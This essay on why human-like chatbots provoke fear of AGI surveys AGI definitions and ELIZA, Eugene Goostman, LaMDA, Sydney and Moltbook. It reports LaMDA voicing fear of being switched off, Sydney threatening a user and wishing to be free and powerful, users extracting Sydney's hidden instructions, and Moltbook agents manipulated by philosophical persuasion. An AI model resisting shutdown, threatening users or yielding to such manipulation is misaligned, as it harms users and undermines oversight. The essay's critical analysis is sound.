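# Human-like chatbots, fear of artificial general intelligence, and the public debate about AI risk

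## How a chatbot's talk can lead to fear of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People have linked the two since ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966 that some users believed understood them. Chatbots have become far more capable since then, and some users and experts now conclude from their conversations with them that AGI exists or soon will, and that people have reason to be afraid. They may be right, though possibly for reasons unrelated to how chatbots talk.

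### How a chatbot produces text

Nearly every well-known chatbot since 2022 runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next word in a passage. A neural network is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. During training, the network computes a probability for each possible next word, and the training program adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text.

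To write, the program runs the same prediction forward. It computes a probability for every word that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and computes again. (LLMs really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do here.) Stephen Wolfram (2023), a physicist and software developer, describes the aim as a "reasonable continuation" of the text, meaning what one would expect a person to write after seeing billions of webpages. If *x* is the text so far, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one computed with the earlier words in place:

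P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she failed her driving test. The invented numbers below are for the first word of its reply at two stages of its development.

| First word of the reply | After training on text only | After further training on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| What | 0.15 | 0.20 |
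| Same | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| lol | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All other words | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Suppose the probability that "sorry" follows "I'm" is 0.5 before the ratings and 0.8 after them. The probability that a reply opens with "I'm sorry" then rises from 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 to 0.62 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50, or from one reply in twenty to about one in two.

Newer systems often write out long working before the answer the user sees, and they can use other software for tasks they do poorly, but most still produce text piece by piece. We can't tell from this procedure alone how much a system must know to carry it out. A network that reliably gives "Ottawa" a high probability after "The capital of Canada is" must hold that fact in some form.

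### Why it sounds like a person

Chatbots sound human in large part because people wrote most of their training text. That text contains many apologies, jokes, opinions and uses of the word "I", so a model that predicts it well will produce the same things.

Human ratings also make a chatbot's talk more human-like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people two or more answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second network to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that network. If raters prefer polite and attentive replies, such replies become more likely, regardless of the system's other abilities.

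Developers also give the system a character. They choose a name, train the model on dialogues in which one helpful speaker answers as "I", and place a description of that speaker before each conversation, usually where the user can't see it. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, notes that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language strengthen the impression of a human voice. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish this kind of design from anthropomorphism, in which an observer attributes human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. The same underlying model could answer in the flat style of a reference book and never use "I", so a chatbot's personal manner is to a fair degree a product decision.

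### One system, several verdicts

What would count as AGI is a separate matter, and researchers have not agreed on it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The yardstick there is labour. (The company has also used a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*.)

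In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, deliberately leaving out economic value. They borrow the structure of human intelligence testing, divide cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, and treat a score of 100 as AGI.

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that generality is the property that matters, and that LLMs that can discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any task in many languages already have it. In *Position* (2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the Levels of AGI scale, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replied that a system must also perform well. Being able to attempt mathematics, for example, is not enough if the system often gets it wrong. Their second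 level, "Competent AGI", requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and they think this level fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how far apart these definitions lie.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth of topics and tasks | Already AGI |
| Morris and colleagues: median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not yet; the leading chatbots of 2023 sat one level lower, at "Emerging AGI" |
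| Hendrycks and colleagues: range of a well-educated adult | 27 out of 100 |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most paid work | Not close; Morris and colleagues match this to their fourth level |

The people in the table disagree about what to count, not necessarily about what GPT-4 could do. The breakdown by Hendrycks and colleagues is especially useful for the question of talk, because it treats reading and writing as only one of ten abilities. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 in total, with full marks for reading and writing and zero for storing new long-term memories.

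Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Given evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that require a human-like profile of abilities or efficient learning of new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The exercise is more a worked illustration than a measurement, because a single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring.

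Stronger systems have not ended the disagreement about AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. One candidate test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come with no instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. By November 2026, *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, listed a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, at 100%. ARC Prize cautions against reading a perfect score as proof of AGI.

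Academics also disagree about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it has in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Lead author Eddy Keming Chen told Erika Johnson, who covered the article for the University of California San Diego, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the capabilities still missing.

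### Conscious, intelligent, dangerous

Some of the confusion comes from using "AGI" to mean other things, rather than from disagreement over thresholds. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas complains to interviewer George Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, a system far beyond people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Others, he says, are really asking whether the system has a soul or is conscious.

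Believing that a system is conscious means believing that it has experiences, such as suffering or enjoyment. General intelligence concerns what the system can do, and danger concerns what it may cause. A dog, for example, can feel without having human-like general intelligence. Psychologists who study how people judge minds find a similar split. Freire and colleagues explain that people rate agency (planning, self-control) separately from experience (pain, pleasure), so someone who credits a machine with agency doesn't necessarily credit it with experience.

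Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. An AI could be dangerous without being conscious or generally intelligent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind today's AI, told Stone that an AI needs no self-awareness to threaten humanity's existence, since a terrorist could use a tool trained in virology to create a pandemic. Such a tool wouldn't have to be good at most intellectual tasks either. And a generally intelligent system might do nothing until someone asked it to. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't count autonomy as part of intelligence, though they also think the growing autonomy of AI systems makes careful design urgent.

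Whether an AI system feels anything and whether it can do serious damage are separate questions, so an argument that chatbots feel nothing doesn't show that they are safe.

### Four steps from talk to fear

The path from a conversation to a fear of AGI has four steps:

1. The system talks like a person.
2. People credit it with a mind, or with understanding.
3. They infer that AGI exists or is near.
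4. They fear it, and act or argue accordingly.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. People see minds even in things that don't talk. In a classic psychology experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving triangles and a circle, and the viewers described a chase, a fight and an escape. Someone can likewise become alarmed by a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without talking to a chatbot.

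A user may fear AGI without believing that a chatbot's human-like talk comes from a mind. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says of chatbots that "we're imagining a mind that isn't there". A user who agrees with her may still conclude from the systems' abilities in mathematics and programming that AGI, by OpenAI's economic definition, is close, and worry about it a good deal.

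People can also see a chatbot as human-like without inferring that it has general intelligence. A man who is sure that his companion chatbot has feelings and desires may never suppose that it could do an accountant's job, yet still fear what he thinks it wants. The belief that AGI has arrived doesn't always lead to fear, either. Brockman and Huang announced its arrival as good news, and Chen and colleagues recommend meeting it with curiosity.

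A step can fail because people don't take it, which surveys and experiments can test, or because they take it and are wrong, which depends on the machines. In the ELIZA effect, people tend to credit a program with understanding because its replies read as if a person wrote them, and they take this step whether or not the program gives them grounds. Freire and colleagues suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent this, since in ordinary life language comes from people and expresses what they think and feel.

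The order of the list also doesn't prove that each step causes the next. HAL, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, talked, had plans of its own and killed most of its crew, decades before anyone could chat with an LLM. Someone who grew up with HAL may already expect a talking computer to have a mind and be dangerous. In that case, the chatbot's fluency contributes less to their fear than it seems to.

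### The main views

Some thinkers consider the ability to converse appropriately on any subject good evidence of general intelligence. Descartes thought this ability was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and Agüera y Arcas argues that machines acquired general intelligence when they acquired language.

Bender and others hold that fluent language misleads, because readers supply the understanding themselves.

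For Bengio the danger depends on what AI systems can do and what goals they pursue, whether or not they resemble people.

Other critics object to the attention that AGI receives. In WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained that companies voicing concern about sentient AI had shown none about harms that AI was already causing.

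## Chatbots taken for minds, from ELIZA to Moltbook

Public debate over these views has come in bursts, usually after the press reported a conversation with one program. Five episodes over sixty years stand out. The programs have very little in common, and there is less evidence of what people believed about them than retellings suggest, especially for ELIZA, the first and most famous.

### ELIZA

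Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s for a mainframe that people used through a typewriter. The program worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules for turning any sentence that contained one of them into a reply. It had no store of facts. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates what the patient says.

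Weizenbaum, in *ELIZA*, the 1966 paper that introduced the program, printed both a sample conversation and the whole DOCTOR script, so anyone can rework the replies by hand. At one point the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program then does the following:

1. It reads from left to right and looks up each word in its keyword list. "Well" isn't there. At the comma, having found no keyword so far, it throws away everything to the left.
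2. "My" is a keyword. The program swaps it for "your", and swaps "me" for "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It tries the first decomposition rule for "my". A decomposition rule is a pattern that cuts a sentence into pieces, and this one needs a family word, such as "mother", somewhere after "your". "Boyfriend" isn't on the family list, so the pattern fails.
4. It tries the second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. This one fits. The pieces are an empty one, then "your", then "boyfriend made you come here".
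5. It applies a reassembly rule, a template for building the reply. The first template for this pattern is (YOUR 3), meaning "your" followed by the third piece. The machine types YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

When another sentence fits this pattern, the program uses the next template, which begins "Why do you say your". This keeps it from echoing the user twice in a row.

The most impressive line in the conversation is a reply the program had saved earlier. Whenever "my" is the top-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program builds a second reply and stores it. Much later the user types only "Bullies", and the program prints the stored reply, a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". This reads like a therapist who has been thinking about the remark and has now seen a connection, but the program used the line because "Bullies"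 matched no keyword. If the user had written "toaster" instead of "boyfriend", she would have received the same two replies with "toaster" in them.

Weizenbaum picked a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient and maintains her sense that someone is listening.

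He reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could sustain the illusion of understanding. People were starting to make important decisions based on computer output, and he was concerned about how they would judge whether to believe it, not about a machine turning on them.

A widely repeated story about ELIZA appeared in Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

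By 1976 Weizenbaum had drawn a much darker conclusion, writing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Psychiatrists worried him too. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes a 1972 interview in which he called many of those around Cambridge, Massachusetts, "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop ELIZA for clinical use. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist with a similar program, had suggested that a computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

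*The Limits of Computation* explains that Weizenbaum's book argued that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. Weizenbaum went further and held that people should not give computers some work, such as therapy and judging court cases, even if computers became able to do it. ELIZA therefore started an argument about which human roles to give to computers, and fear of general machine intelligence had little part in it.

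### Did people really believe in ELIZA?

Some did, probably, but nobody counted them. The 1966 paper gives no number of users and doesn't describe what Weizenbaum told them beforehand.

The published sample conversation is also not a straightforward transcript. Berry and Ciston, who belong to a group that studies Weizenbaum's archive, compared its versions. In a printout from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father and her mother is not mentioned, whereas in the published text she hopes to get along with her mother. The archive also holds hand-edited copies. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, and they say the "young lady" in his later accounts may be a composite.

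There is better evidence for the machine's half of the dialogue. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the recovered original code, once running again, produced the published replies from the 1966 script in all but two places. This doesn't show whether an unhappy young woman ever typed the other lines.

The secretary's story also differs between tellings. In the 1967 version she asks for a turn, but in a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says that he called her into his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder to make sure that everything was working. Rebecca Roach, a literary scholar at the University of Birmingham, searched the MIT archive for her but didn't find a name, as Roach recounts in The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*. She very likely existed, since Berry and Ciston added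 a note in August 2024 that they now believed they knew who she was and were debating how to acknowledge her.

Only Weizenbaum's account survives, so we don't know what his secretary thought. She may have felt that the program understood her, but she may just as well have disliked typing about her private life while her boss read along. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary is listening. Her request that he leave the room seems like weak evidence that she was "delusional".

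Two other accounts support the more modest claim that people confided in the program, sometimes knowing full well what it was, and that some of them argued about its intelligence. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, the writer Pamela McCorduck watched a visiting computer scientist named Yershov confide worries about his wife and children to the Doctor program at Stanford. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a 1967 complaint by researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, who used ELIZA to study conversation, that its plausible replies often led to disputes over whether the computer was intelligent.

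Shrager also corrects the usual picture of Weizenbaum as an innocent inventor horrified by his own creation. In 1962 Weizenbaum had already published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", an article about a program that played the board game gomoku. In it he proposed, with some malice, that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program should measure success by how many observers it fools and for how long. In Shrager's reading, Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, but hardly anyone did the studies. A programmer in Cambridge wrote a copy that spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and in 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed another, a couple of pages long. Most people who have tried "ELIZA" have used a descendant of one of these copies.

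Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that the original ELIZA was a far more sophisticated platform than its reputation as a simple therapist suggests. That may be true of its architecture, but the boyfriend exchange needed very little of it.

### Eugene Goostman

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversational test to replace the question of whether machines can think. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do so well in the test that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Organisers of later contests turned this prediction into a pass mark, so that a program passed the Turing test if it fooled more than 30 per cent of judges.

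On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held such a contest at the Royal Society in London. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of the 30 judges, or 33 per cent, that it was human. The university announced that a "supercomputer" had passed the test for the first time in history, and newspapers around the world repeated the claim. The program was an ordinary chatbot that Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and their colleagues had begun in St Petersburg in 2001. It matched the judge's words against patterns and answered from a large stock of prepared lines, much as ELIZA did with a small one.

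Eugene was presented as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa with a guinea pig and imperfect English, and this persona did much to excuse the program's poor answers. Veselov said that the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything. ELIZA's role as a therapist had helped hide its limits in a similar way. Judges would be suspicious of an evasive or garbled answer from an adult native speaker, but they would expect one from a foreign schoolboy. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked an online version how many legs a camel has, it answered that the number was somewhere between two and four.

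Critics had several complaints, and they were mostly right. Turing had offered the 30 per cent as a prediction and never said that a machine which reached it could think. The margin was also tiny, since one more sceptical judge would have brought the score down to exactly 30 per cent. It may not even have been a first. At a festival in India in 2011, an audience had voted another chatbot, Cleverbot, 59 per cent human, though under looser rules. (More recent experiments, with LLMs and many more judges, make a much better case that a machine can pass.)

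Hardly anyone took Eugene for a mind or feared it. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event, called it a milestone but warned mainly that criminals could commit fraud with a program that passes for a trusted person. Researchers looked for a test that was harder to bluff. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested asking a program to watch a video and answer questions about it. Others favoured asking what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". A prize for solving these sentences was announced within weeks, and by about 2020 language models answered most of them correctly.

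### LaMDA

The next controversy involved LaMDA, an LLM that Google built for dialogue and trained further on people's ratings of how sensible, specific and interesting its answers were. LaMDA generated its replies instead of using ones people had written in advance.

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA in late 2021 to check whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was a person. In a conversation he later published, he and a colleague told LaMDA they assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. "Absolutely," LaMDA replied. "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Elsewhere it described a deep fear of being switched off, which it said would be exactly like death.

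Lemoine opened by assuming that LaMDA was sentient, and a language model with LaMDA's training will tend to go along with such an assumption. Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI, illustrated this by interviewing GPT-3, a comparable OpenAI model, about being a squirrel. GPT-3 described the excitement of running, jumping and playing all day. Lemoine had also joined several sessions into one text and edited the human side for readability, although he said that he left LaMDA's answers unchanged.

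A smaller exchange is even more telling. Nitasha Tiku, who broke the story in the *Washington Post* in June 2022, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no, it was an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine's explanation was that she had treated it like a robot, so it had behaved like one. He meant this as a defence. But if LaMDA claims to be a person to those who expect a person and denies it to those who expect a machine, then neither statement is much use as testimony about what it is. (It doesn't follow that LaMDA had no experiences. It follows that asking was a poor way to find out.)

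Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". It did not publish the review. The company had already put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality, and it dismissed him in July. Blaise Agüera y Arcas was one of the executives who had looked into Lemoine's claims and rejected them. Around the time the story broke, he wrote in *The Economist* that his own conversations with LaMDA had made him feel that he was talking to something intelligent, though he did not conclude, as Lemoine had, that it was a person. A year later, he argued that LLMs had achieved general intelligence.

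Lemoine wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He wasn't warning that the machine was dangerous, so the debate turned first to machine consciousness and rights. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both led AI ethics research at Google before the company forced them out, tried to redirect it. They wrote that they had warned Google about people perceiving a mind behind fluent text, and that talk of sentience distracted from the harm that such systems and their makers were already causing.

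### Sydney

Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers on 7 February 2023. It later confirmed that the system ran on GPT-4, which had not been released when testing began. Within days, users got the chatbot to reveal the hidden instructions that described its character, including its internal code name, Sydney.

Bing could also search the web for information about its users, whereas ELIZA could only return what a user had typed in the same session. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had posted some of Bing's hidden instructions on Twitter, asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It found his posts, called him a threat and told him that its rules were more important than not harming him.

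On 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had the conversation with Bing that made the front pages. It lasted about two hours. Roose asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds hidden desires. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it wrote that it loved him, and it kept returning to the subject after he tried to talk about something else. It also told him that he was not happily married, and he replied that he was.

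Next-word prediction explains much of this, since the text the chatbot continues includes its own replies. After an hour of confession and longing, the most likely continuation is more of the same, and human writing contains plenty of examples, from love letters to stories about computers that want to be free. Microsoft gave a similar explanation, writing that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead Bing to give answers outside its intended tone, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It began to relax the limits within days, while some users campaigned, more or less in jest, to free Sydney.

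The limit kept conversations from drifting so far but left the underlying model unchanged, which bothered people who worried about more than the chatbot's tone. Roose wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient, but he feared that such a system could learn to influence people and talk them into doing harm. His worry was quite different from Lemoine's because he did not, at least on reflection, believe the chatbot had a mind. Researchers who already feared advanced AI cared little whether Sydney meant anything by its threats. They were concerned that one of the largest companies in the world had released a system whose behaviour it had failed to foresee, and that the next version would be more capable.

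Five weeks after Roose's article, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before the letter, along with test results that gave people separate reasons for concern, so the letter can't simply be attributed to Sydney.

### Moltbook

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools instead of only replying in text. Moltbook, a forum only for agents, opened in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes a site that looked like Reddit, with topic communities and comment threads, where agents posted through an interface for programs and people mostly looked on. An owner set up each agent, usually with software that let an LLM use the owner's files, email and other accounts. At regular intervals (the "heartbeat"), the software activated the agent, which could then read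 the forum and post.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in nine days. Many posts were about the agents' own nature. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists early titles such as "Do AI Assistants Dream of Electric Sheep?", after the Philip K. Dick novel, and "What Does Authentic Connection Feel Like for AI?". Other posts announced religions or issued manifestos against humanity. Agents called their owners "my human".

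Screenshots spread fast, and some observers wondered whether AI agents were taking off on their own. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". A cryptocurrency that capitalised on the excitement rose by 1,800 per cent. To onlookers, Moltbook differed from LaMDA and Sydney because the agents appeared to be saying these things to each other, with nobody asking leading questions.

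The security firm Wiz undermined that appearance when it found that roughly 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents registered on the site, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to identify which posts had people behind them by looking at their timing. An agent running on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular times, so irregular posting suggests that its owner keeps stepping in. The study also examined what happened to each theme after the site went down and restarted. Four of six viral phenomena either originated with accounts that posted irregularly or declined sharply after the restart. The platform's own design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. The claims of consciousness, the religion and the anti-human manifestos came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct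 human prompting.

This is good evidence against the idea that machine minds had found each other and begun to plot, but weaker evidence about who wrote what. An odd posting time can mean that the owner dictated a manifesto, or only that he told his agent at midnight to look at Moltbook. Even an agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule follows instructions that a person wrote, so there may be no clear division between the human's words and the machine's.

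Zhang and colleagues give a different account of the same events, in which the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. The timing evidence makes "spontaneously" hard to defend, at least for the religion. Their other findings give less cause for excitement. Posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1, so the manifestos in the screenshots were unrepresentative. Only 4.1 per cent of interactions were reciprocated, nearly nine comments in ten were shallow, and the agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted least with the others.

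Some of the sharpest mockery of Moltbook was posted on Moltbook itself. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post of 6 February in which an agent tells the others that their stories of freedom all take place while their owners have the laptop closed: "You're not exercising agency. You're filling the gap." This doesn't show that the agent saw its situation more clearly than the others did, since an LLM can write a debunking as easily as a manifesto, and the owner may have asked for one. The same caution applies to an agent in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how people keep their agents' posts from all sounding alike. That agent distinguishes its own posts from "general assertions about AI consciousness", which by then had become a stock theme of the site.

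### What else the programs could do

In all five episodes, people supplied much of what others then took for the machine's own mind. Weizenbaum and Eugene's programmers gave their chatbots roles that excused ignorance. Lemoine's question assumed that the chatbot was sentient, Roose asked Sydney for a shadow self, and the owners on Moltbook prompted their agents. What people believed about the chatbots also varied more than the phrase "taken for minds" suggests. The secretary may have wanted only privacy, the judges at the Royal Society made a quick guess about who was typing, and Roose said Sydney was not sentient. Of the main figures, only Lemoine plainly concluded that he had met a person.

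Experts who deny that a chatbot has a mind still sound much like Weizenbaum, but they can no longer fully explain how the program produces its replies. Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by remarking that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". This works for ELIZA because a reader can follow the boyfriend reply from keyword to template and see that nothing is left over. Nobody can do this for LaMDA or GPT-4, which compute their replies from billions of adjustable values. Lemoine's critics made strong points about his leading question and the way such models learn. Those points show why the words are weak evidence of a mind, but they don't fully explain what the system is doing.

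The programs' other abilities have changed even more. ELIZA could only rearrange sentences, and Eugene was unsure how many legs a camel has. Anyone who inferred general intelligence from their talk was wrong. GPT-4 could write working computer code and pass professional exams, and the agents on Moltbook could operate their owners' software. Shrager wrote in 2024 that LLMs are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a conversation takes a new direction. That was exaggerated even then, and it doesn't describe current systems.

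Talk among agents can do damage even when there is no machine mind behind it. A person may have written the post urging agents to throw off their owners, but an agent that reads it may have the password to someone's email. Zhang and colleagues found that hostile posts on Moltbook drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones. They also found that persuasion manipulated agents far more effectively than technical commands hidden in the text, and that the most effective attacks used philosophical framing.

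## The view that fluent conversation is a sign of general intelligence

People who regard conversation as good evidence of intelligence mean a conversation with a sceptical questioner who can pick any subject and keeps pressing for answers. This is more demanding than a chat with ELIZA or Eugene Goostman. Turing described such a conversation in 1950, when no machine could come close to holding one.

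### Turing's oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing described his test as a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

Typing hides the machine's looks and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, but the interrogator can still ask about almost any field of human activity. In Turing's sample exchange, the machine declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge because it "never could write poetry", but it finds the winning move in a chess problem. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing may well have planted the error, since he writes later that a machine playing this game would make deliberate mistakes to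 avoid giving itself away.

Turing made a stronger case for treating fluent conversation as a sign of intelligence in a second exchange. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination of a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks if "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine doubts that he is serious, since "a winter's day" means a typical one.

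Within a few lines the machine has to deal with metre, flattery, Dickens and the ordinary use of a phrase, without knowing which will come next. A machine that could only recite the sonnet would fail at the first question. Turing wrote that teachers use such examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

Turing treated success in the imitation game as enough to show that a machine can think, but he didn't treat failure as proof that it can't, since a machine might think so differently from us that it played badly. He also pointed out that nobody can feel another person's thoughts. We follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no good reason not to extend it to a machine that could keep giving satisfactory answers.

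Turing was writing about thinking, and the step to *general* intelligence came later. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that the word "intelligence" hardly appears in Turing's paper after the title, and he doubts that Turing would have assumed even people have general intelligence. The modern argument relies mostly on Turing's point about range. If an examiner can ask about anything, a system that keeps answering well must be able to do many things.

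### What good prediction requires

A machine might pass an exam by looking up stored answers. The argument from prediction is a reason to think an LLM does more than this, because some text is very hard to predict without working out what it is about.

Turing's sum can serve as an example. Suppose the training text contains "34957 + 70764 =" and then the correct answer, which we can treat as one word. If the network gave that answer a probability of *p*, the usual penalty is

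penalty = −log₂ *p*

so a probability of 1/2 costs 1, a probability of 1/4 costs 2, and certainty costs nothing. Two five-digit numbers can add up to any of 179,999 totals. A network that knows only this, and gives each total the same probability, pays log₂ 179,999, or about 17.5. If it gives the right total a probability of 0.99, it pays about 0.01.

The network can't memorise every sum of two five-digit numbers, because there are 90,000 × 90,000 = 8.1 billion of them and most will never appear in its training text. To predict the rest well, it needs some procedure equivalent to addition. The same reasoning applies, less exactly, to predicting the name of the disease in a case report after the doctor has listed the symptoms.

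Sébastien Bubeck, who led a Microsoft team that tested GPT-4, made one of the strongest versions of this argument. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), he recalled that networks trained to label photographs learn to detect edges without being told to, because shapes in images are made of edges. He suggested that GPT-4's training text was so large and varied that the only way to make sense of it was "for the system to become intelligent". He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" but also a reasonable hypothesis.

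In support, Bubeck described an experiment in which his group trained one network on systems of equations and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. He said both networks could solve systems with three variables, like those in their training, but only the second could solve systems with four or five. He thought this was because the varied text had forced it to find more general principles, not because it had learned from the Wikipedia page on linear equations.

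The experiment supports the idea that varied text can improve a skill that seems unrelated to it. This is a much weaker claim than that intelligence is the one thing that makes sense of all text. Learning to add lowers a network's penalty, but so does learning a partial method, and training may not find a complete one. By Bubeck's own account, GPT-4 still made primary-school mistakes when adding two numbers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on why large models seem to acquire arithmetic suddenly. If testers give partial credit for correct digits and include easier sums, the improvement is gradual. So a network that predicts text very well has probably learned a good deal about its subject matter, but we have to test how much.

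Agüera y Arcas has since taken a bolder position. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, he argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that intelligence *is* prediction, and that it has existed continuously from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. On that view, an LLM is intelligent almost by definition. This will not persuade anyone who rejects the definition, and it makes being intelligent much less impressive.

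### Hinton's change of mind

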